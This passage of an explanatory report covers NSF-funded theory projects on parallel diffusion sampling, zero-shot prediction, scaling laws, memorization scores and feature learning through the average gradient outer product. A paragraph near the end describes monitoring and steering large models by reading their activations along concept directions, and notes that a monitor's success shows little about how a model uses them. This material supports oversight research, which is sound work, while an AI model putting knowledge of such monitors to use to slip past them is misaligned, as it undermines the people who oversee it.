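The Stanford project's other goal is to speed up generation. A diffusion sampler is slow because each step needs the result of the one before. Under standard theory, a target with d numbers needs about d sequential steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Anari and colleagues reduced this to about √d rounds, each of which may include many denoiser calls in parallel. Their paper appeared in November 2025 and addresses this goal, but the matching subject and date do not establish that the grant paid for it.

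The method, which they call speculative rejection sampling, guesses a whole stretch of the path at once:

1. Compute the denoiser's output at the start of the stretch and use that same output for every step in it. No step has to wait for another, so the computer can draw them all together.
2. Call the denoiser at every point of the guessed path in parallel. Compare how likely the true process was to take this path with how likely the simplified process was, and accept or reject the whole stretch at random according to the ratio.
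3. After a rejection, split the stretch into shorter ones, repeat the procedure on each, and run growing batches of such attempts in parallel until one passes a second random test. This test corrects for the paths that the first one accepted, so the final output has the same distribution as the step-by-step method.

The gain comes from checking a stretch of steps as a whole. Earlier methods checked one step at a time and stopped at the first rejection. Suppose a stretch has 10,000 steps and the guess is off by the same small amount ε at each step. A step-by-step check will usually accept the whole stretch only if ε is well below 1/10,000. With the joint check, ε well below 1/100 is enough.

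The theorem assumes that the target lies within a bounded region and allows a small amount of blur in the output. The speed-up reduces waiting time but not total computation. The theorem also describes how waiting time grows for large d more than any speed-up a user would notice. For d = 1,000,000, √d is 1,000, but the matching bound for any-order text models also includes the cube of log d, about 2,600 at that size, which would cancel the saving. Practical image generators often take only tens of steps already, though without such a guarantee. Anari and colleagues note that no parallel speed-up is possible in the worst case for models that can only write from left to right.

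A more serious limitation is the quality of the denoiser. The proof requires a denoiser that is exact or has a small error at every input. Training only makes the error small on average, so it may be large at inputs that rarely occur. In *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling*, which was funded by other NSF awards, Kou and Wang (2026) studied denoisers with this weaker kind of accuracy. They proved that for some fairly ordinary targets, mixtures of Gaussians with nearly equal spread in every direction, any method that makes at most a polynomial number of calls per round needs at least about d^(1/3) rounds. For certain boxes that are vastly thinner in some directions than in others, the number of rounds needed is proportional to d. The √d guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to a trained network, and the far larger speed-ups one might expect from parallel hardware are impossible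 for some targets.

### Why do large models work anyway?

The Washington–Wisconsin team, by contrast, plans to investigate how leading models perform so well "despite fundamental theoretical barriers", according to the abstract of its project, *Mathematical Frontiers of Generative AI* (awards 2502281 and 2502282). Columbia University describes Diakonikolas, the Wisconsin investigator and a former Columbia student, as an expert in large-scale optimization. She holds a separate $700,000 NSF award for research on learning when the data distribution changes.

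The full NSF abstract lists three lines of research: new mathematical analyses of diffusion models, data strategies for zero-shot inference, and scaling laws that show how to get the most accuracy from a given amount of computing. Its stated aims include advancing the capabilities of AI models and keeping the US "the global leader in AI" for the sake of prosperity, national security and competitiveness. The abstract does not mention safety or reliability, though explaining why models work could also help with both.

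### What controls the error in zero-shot prediction

Zero-shot prediction means performing a task without labeled examples of it. The best-known case is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from captioned images to turn each image and caption into a list of numbers, so that matching pairs get similar lists. To classify a photo, a user writes prompts such as "photo of a cat" and "photo of a dog" and picks the class whose prompt matches the photo best. CLIP raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, from 11.5 to 76.2 percent.

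Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, asked how far this can fall short of ordinary supervised learning. They compared two ideal predictors. The direct one predicts the label from the image as well as unlimited labeled data would allow. The indirect one goes from the image to the captions it might have, and from those captions to the label. Their main theorem states that the average squared difference between the two predictions is at most a constant times

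residual dependence + prompt bias

Residual dependence measures how much the image still reveals about the label once the caption is known. It is zero if the caption contains everything in the image that is relevant to the label. If captions say only "a plane at an airport" and the task is to name the aircraft model, residual dependence is large, and no choice of prompts will reduce it. Prompt bias measures how much the relationship between captions and labels in the user's prompts differs from the true one. It is large if the label "crane" refers to the bird but the user writes prompts about construction machines. The theorem assumes that a given image would have the same distribution of captions in the training data and in the task, plus some technical conditions.

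A real model also has estimation error, because it learns from only N image–caption pairs and uses only M prompts. For one method, Mehta and Harchaoui bounded this error by a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, a term that shrinks as 1/M, and a penalty that does not shrink with more data if the prompts don't resemble the training captions. They derived these rates for kernel methods, a classical family of algorithms easier to analyze than neural networks, so the rates are not guarantees about CLIP. The split into residual dependence and prompt bias applies regardless of the algorithm.

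The experiments support the parts of the theory they could test. In a simulation, models trained by CLIP's method came closer to the direct predictor's accuracy as the residual dependence was reduced. On ImageNet photos with their original captions, Mehta and Harchaoui used real captions from other photos of the same class as prompts, which removes the prompt bias. About 10 captions per class beat the 18 standard templates. Accuracy kept rising until about 100 captions per class, and in one case the gain was almost 15 percentage points.

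Prompts written by a language model had mixed results. On a texture test, they raised top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five best guesses) by nearly 20 points for two of the three models. On flowers, the single template "a photo of a ___, a type of flower" often did better than many generated descriptions.

The theorem suggests collecting captions that mention what will be predicted in later tasks, but it is less useful as a check before deployment. Estimating either quantity for a new task generally requires images with both captions and labels, and a user with enough labels would have little reason to rely on zero-shot prediction. Mehta and Harchaoui acknowledge funding from three other NSF awards and two other federal agencies, but not from Harchaoui's award 2502281, so this work too is groundwork for the project.

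### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data or computing behind it. A common form is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is now the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and E the error that remains however large both become. Researchers usually estimate the constants by training many models and fitting a curve. Training cost is roughly proportional to N times D, so for a fixed budget a larger model means less data. The best choice makes N grow as the budget to the power β/(α+β). If α and β are equal, a developer with 100 times the budget should use a model 10 times larger and 10 times as much data.

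The Washington–Wisconsin team also wants scaling laws for inference and generation, which use compute after training. For a diffusion model, this compute is the number of steps times the compute per denoiser call. The same total could cover 50 steps with one network or 25 steps with a network that needs twice as much compute per call, and a scaling law would predict which gives better samples. Two 2026 papers, *Abra* and *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, deal with training.

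A law for generation would have to predict sample quality, but denoising error is easier to measure. In Montanari and Vu's matrix example, a curve fitted to denoising error could look excellent at every size while the model kept producing blank matrices.

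## What models keep from their training data: the memorization and feature-learning projects

A trained model can memorize particular examples, such as a sentence containing someone's phone number, as well as learn patterns that many examples share, such as the rules of grammar. Developers usually want only the patterns, but training has no step that separates the two. One MFAI project is about memorization, and another is about feature learning, or how training shapes a model's internal representation of its input.

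Hayden Schaeffer, a mathematician at UCLA, works on the $1 million memorization project with two engineers at Purdue, Abolfazl Hashemi and Kaushik Roy. NSF lists one of the project's two grants, ending September 30, 2028, at up to $333,000, which leaves about $667,000 for the other.

In the abstract, the team names privacy violations, copyright infringement and failure to generalize beyond the training data as risks of memorization. It expects its work to lead to models less prone to privacy violations, adversarial attacks and overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. The plan's three themes are measures of memorization that take little compute, the trade-offs between memorization and other properties of a model, and tests in applications.

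### Scoring a single example

The standard definition compares models trained with and without an example. For example i, the memorization score is

P(correct on i, trained on all the data) − P(correct on i, trained on all the data except i)

The probabilities are needed because training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can give different models.

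Suppose a collection of photos includes a cat that somebody labeled "dog". A researcher trains 20 networks on the full collection, and 19 of them label this photo "dog". Of 20 networks trained without the photo, only one does. The score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the networks almost certainly learned the label from the photo itself. For an ordinary cat photo, the counts might be 20 and 19, which gives a score of 0.05, because networks can learn the correct label from the other cat photos in the collection.

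Computing exact scores takes too long. With 50,000 photos and 20 retrainings for each, the researcher needs a million training runs, or about 114 years on one machine at an hour per run. If the researcher instead trains 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 percent of the photos, every photo is missing from about 600 of the training sets and present in about 1,400, so the same networks can be used for all 50,000 scores. These runs take 83 days on the same machine. Even 2,000 runs are infeasible for a large language model, because a single run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

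Another method takes less computation because it uses numbers that training already produces. To adjust the network's parameters, the computer calculates the loss on each example, a measure of how wrong the network is. Adding up an example's loss over the whole run takes very little extra computation. The network learns an ordinary cat photo early, because training on the other cat photos also lowers the loss on this one, so its total stays small. Training on those photos pushes the network away from the mislabeled photo's label, so that photo's loss stays high until the network memorizes it. Over four passes through the data, the ordinary photo might have losses of 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 2.0, and the mislabeled one 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a total of 7.5.

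*Towards Memorization Estimation: Fast, Formal and Free*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, is part of the search for such shortcuts. NSF's publication record lists it under an earlier grant, award 2313109, so it is groundwork for the project.

This kind of proxy can mislead because a blurry photo that the network never learns has a high total loss but a memorization score of zero, since the network gets it wrong whether or not the photo is in its training data. The score can also miss memorization of repeated data. If a passage appears 100 times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so the score is close to zero even if the model can reproduce the passage word for word. The team plans to use its proxies for removing duplicates and for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained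 on certain data.

### When memorization helps

Removing all memorization would be a mistake if many inputs are rare. The team's abstract mentions "long-tailed data distributions", in which each unusual case is rare but unusual cases together are common.

A training set of 10,000 bird photos might contain 9,000 photos of ten common species and one photo each of 1,000 rare species. If new photos come in the same mix, one in ten will show a rare species. A model that learned only the features many photos share would misidentify nearly all of these, while a model that memorized each photo could identify many of them. Preventing memorization could therefore lower accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

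Someone has to decide which memorized examples the model should keep, because the score does not show this. A photo of a rare bird, a mislabeled photo of a cat and a patient's scan could all score 0.9. The decision depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the patient agreed to the scan's use.

Privacy guarantees have the same problem. Differential privacy, the most widely used mathematical definition of privacy in machine learning, requires that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. No example can therefore have a memorization score above 1 − e^(−ε), which is about 0.095 when ε is 0.1. Suppose a model trained without the only photo of a rare bird species recognizes that species 10 percent of the time. With the photo in the training data and ε = 0.1, it can recognize the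 species at most about 11 percent of the time, so it learns almost nothing from the photo.

The team also wants to relate memorization to replicability, which presumably means whether a second training run produces a model that behaves the same way. A prediction that depends on one photo will probably change if the model is retrained on a sample that lacks that photo.

The team lists test problems that involve several dynamical systems (systems that change over time under fixed rules), federated learning, and incentives in human decision-making. Federated learning is a natural test because a device with unusual data holds a set of rare cases, and the model that all the devices share can work well for that device's owner only by keeping information that may also expose the owner. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include large language models, although UCLA's announcement notes that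 researchers have already observed memorization in them.

### The feature-learning grant and its likely partner

Daniel Hsu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is the principal investigator on MFAI award 2502259. He lists its title in his CV as *Collaborative Research: MFAI: Emergence of features in modern machine learning*. The $475,000 grant runs from October 2025 to September 2028.

The partner grant is probably award 2502258. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) acknowledges support from "MFAI 2502258", and the other two split MFAI projects also have consecutive award numbers. Mikhail Belkin and Neil Mallinar are at the University of California San Diego, which probably holds the grant. Belkin and Hsu have also written several papers together, including some on double descent, one of the puzzles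 in NSF's call. The amount of the partner grant is unknown, but it must be at least $25,000 for the project to reach the program's minimum.

In its NSF abstract, the team says that AI needs foundations to "diagnose and remedy problems" in existing systems, such as a language model miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". The team suspects that such errors come from how models represent text, and hopes that a theory of representations will show which errors are unavoidable. It also wants to develop alternatives to neural networks, which would reduce the risk of relying on one technology while "suggesting directions for improving or controlling current architectures". The team doesn't tie either quoted aim to a more specific safety goal.

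### Which directions matter

A feature, in this line of research, is a combination of input numbers that matters for the task. One way to find features is to look at the gradient of a trained model f, which lists how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) multiplies this list by itself to form a square matrix and averages the result over the training examples:

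M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

For example, let f = 3x₁ + 3x₂, with a third input that has no effect. The gradient is (3, 3, 0) everywhere, so M is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| x₂ | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sum of the first two inputs matters, and M has rank one, meaning it contains a single direction. If a model has thousands of inputs but relies on a few combinations of them, its matrix has low rank.

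A recursive feature machine uses this matrix to learn. It starts from a kernel machine, an older kind of model that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and cannot learn which features matter. The recursive version repeats two steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data, with a similarity measure that depends on a matrix M. At the start, M treats all inputs alike.
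2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model and use it, usually after taking its square root, as the new M. Differences along influential directions now count for more, and differences along irrelevant ones for less.

A model can reveal the relevant features with far fewer examples than it needs to predict accurately. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* for targets that depend on a few hidden combinations of many inputs. Suppose the target is u + u³, where u is an unknown weighted combination of 100 inputs. Ignoring constants, a standard kernel method needs about 100³, or a million, examples to predict the target accurately. But the AGOP can reveal the weights in u from about 100^1.5, or 1,000, examples, because the simple part of the target, u, depends on the same combination as u³. After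 that, the model only has to learn a function of one number. The proof assumes random inputs of +1 and −1 and requires that no single input dominates u. Other NSF awards paid for this work.

### Addition on a clock

Modular arithmetic is one of the project's main test problems. Addition modulo 5 works like a clock with five hours, so 3 + 4 = 2. The model receives each number as five digits, one of them 1 and the rest 0. For example, 3 is 0 0 0 1 0, and a pair of numbers is ten digits. This encoding gives the model no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 3 comes before 4.

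A kernel machine can measure the similarity of two pairs of numbers, x and x′, as (xᵀMx′)². At the start, this similarity depends only on how many numbers the pairs share in the same position. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) share none, so their similarity is zero, although both add up to 4.

During training, the part of M that links the first number with the second becomes circulant: each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Here is an example for modulo 5:

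| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **1** | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **3** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| **4** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If we call this table C and assume for simplicity that the rest of M is zero, the similarity of (a, b) and (a′, b′) is the square of C[a, b′] + C[a′, b]. In a circulant matrix, an entry depends only on the column number minus the row number. The two entries therefore lie on the same diagonal exactly when b′ − a = b − a′, or equivalently, a + b = a′ + b′.

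For (1, 3) and (2, 2), both entries are 1 and the similarity is 4. For (1, 3) and (2, 0), which have different sums, the entries are −1 and 1 and the similarity is 0. With this table, any two pairs with the same sum have similarity 4, while pairs with different sums average 1.6. The model can now find the answer from the training pairs most similar to the new one. The numbers in the first row hardly matter. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues found in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) that standard kernel machines easily learn modular arithmetic from random circulant features.

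A matrix can also be both circulant and low-rank. If the entries of a circulant matrix follow a single wave, cos(2π(j − i)/p), the matrix has rank two however large p is. Its two directions place the p numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The features form gradually, but accuracy on new data jumps. In this pattern, which researchers call grokking, a model fits its training data almost at once, does no better than guessing on new data for a long time, and then quickly improves to near-perfect accuracy. In *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, the recursive feature machine's training loss was zero throughout and its test loss did not change in the early rounds, so the coming jump was not visible in either. It was visible in the feature matrix, where a circulant pattern was already forming. Neural networks trained on modular arithmetic gave similar results.

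### When less data works better

Tomàs and colleagues tested what a recursive feature machine needs in its training data. When they trained the model on a random half of the 3,721 input pairs for addition modulo 61, it got all the others right. They then trained it on every pair except the 61 doubles, such as (7, 7). Although this was nearly twice as much data, the model got every double wrong.

Moving one random pair from the training set to the test set raised the accuracy to 98 percent with a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance. The quadratic kernel from the example above needed more changes. For multiplication, the team used the corresponding symmetry to choose a different set of pairs to hold out.

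| Task, modulo 61 | Kernel | Accuracy before | Accuracy after moving random pairs to the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gaussian | 0% | 98% (1 pair) |
| Addition | Quadratic | 0% | 62% (100 pairs), 91% (200 pairs) |
| Multiplication | Gaussian | 0% | 13% (10 pairs), 98% (20 pairs) |
| Multiplication | Quadratic | 0% | 65% (100 pairs), 97% (200 pairs) |

The cause is a symmetry in the data. Without the doubles, every training pair (a, b) has a mirror image (b, a) in the training set with the same answer. The model learned only that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which doesn't help with (7, 7) because swapping its numbers gives the same pair. Removing one random pair leaves another without its mirror image, and the model then learns the full pattern. When the team removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero however many it removed.

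In another test, Tomàs and colleagues started the model with features that encoded only the swap of the two numbers and trained it to add modulo 29 on a random half of the pairs. They predicted that it would answer a new pair correctly only if the same pair in reverse order was in the training data. The prediction was correct for every pair.

The experiment also shows that low memorization scores do not guarantee generalization. When the training set contains no doubles, the model will almost certainly still get any single training pair right if the team leaves it out, because its mirror image remains. The score should therefore be close to zero for nearly every training pair, yet the model fails on all the doubles. A test on randomly chosen pairs would not have exposed this failure either, because choosing them at random breaks the symmetry.

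These findings are experimental, and Tomàs and colleagues leave the proofs to later work. They also point out that most datasets have no such complete symmetry. For example, no simple set of transformations turns every handwritten 7 into every other handwritten 7. Changing the data is not always necessary, since starting the model with features for a different symmetry brought accuracy on the held-out pairs back to 100 percent.

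### From small models to large ones

Some evidence from larger models supports the feature-learning work. In *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (*Science*, 2024), Belkin and three colleagues introduced the AGOP as an account of feature learning and found that it captured the features of several types of network, including transformer-based language models. Belkin said in UC San Diego's *How do neural networks learn* that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks pick out what is relevant.

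The finding is a correlation between the AGOP and the weights of trained networks, which does not prove that training produces features in this way. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) call the proposed link an educated guess without a theoretical basis and say it is unclear when it might fail. Belkin, who helped propose the link, is a co-author. The paper offers an alternative derived from the mathematics of training.

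This research also includes work on monitoring large models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), researchers trained a recursive feature machine on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, to predict how strongly a given concept is present. The main directions of the resulting AGOP distinguish strong from weak instances of the concept. A monitor can measure activity along these directions, and a developer can try to change the model's behavior by pushing its activations along them. This is the closest the work comes to the "controlling" in the project's abstract. But a successful monitor shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, not how the large model came to represent it or whether the model uses those directions when it answers.

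Recursive feature machines have practical uses that theory does not yet cover. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists uses in monitoring, analyzing data tables and speeding up training, but its theory covers only linear models, which cannot represent modular addition. Some of the Columbia grant's work is on transformers themselves, such as *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), which acknowledges award 2502259.

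It is harder to check whether the memorization work carries over to large models. On a small network, a researcher can compare a proxy with the true score by retraining the network thousands of times, but nobody can afford to do that with a leading language model. Such a model may also see most passages only once, so there would be no series of losses to add up. The Schaeffer team would have to prove that its proxy bounds the true score under conditions that large models meet, or test it indirectly, for instance by planting unique sentences in the training data and checking whether the model can reproduce them.
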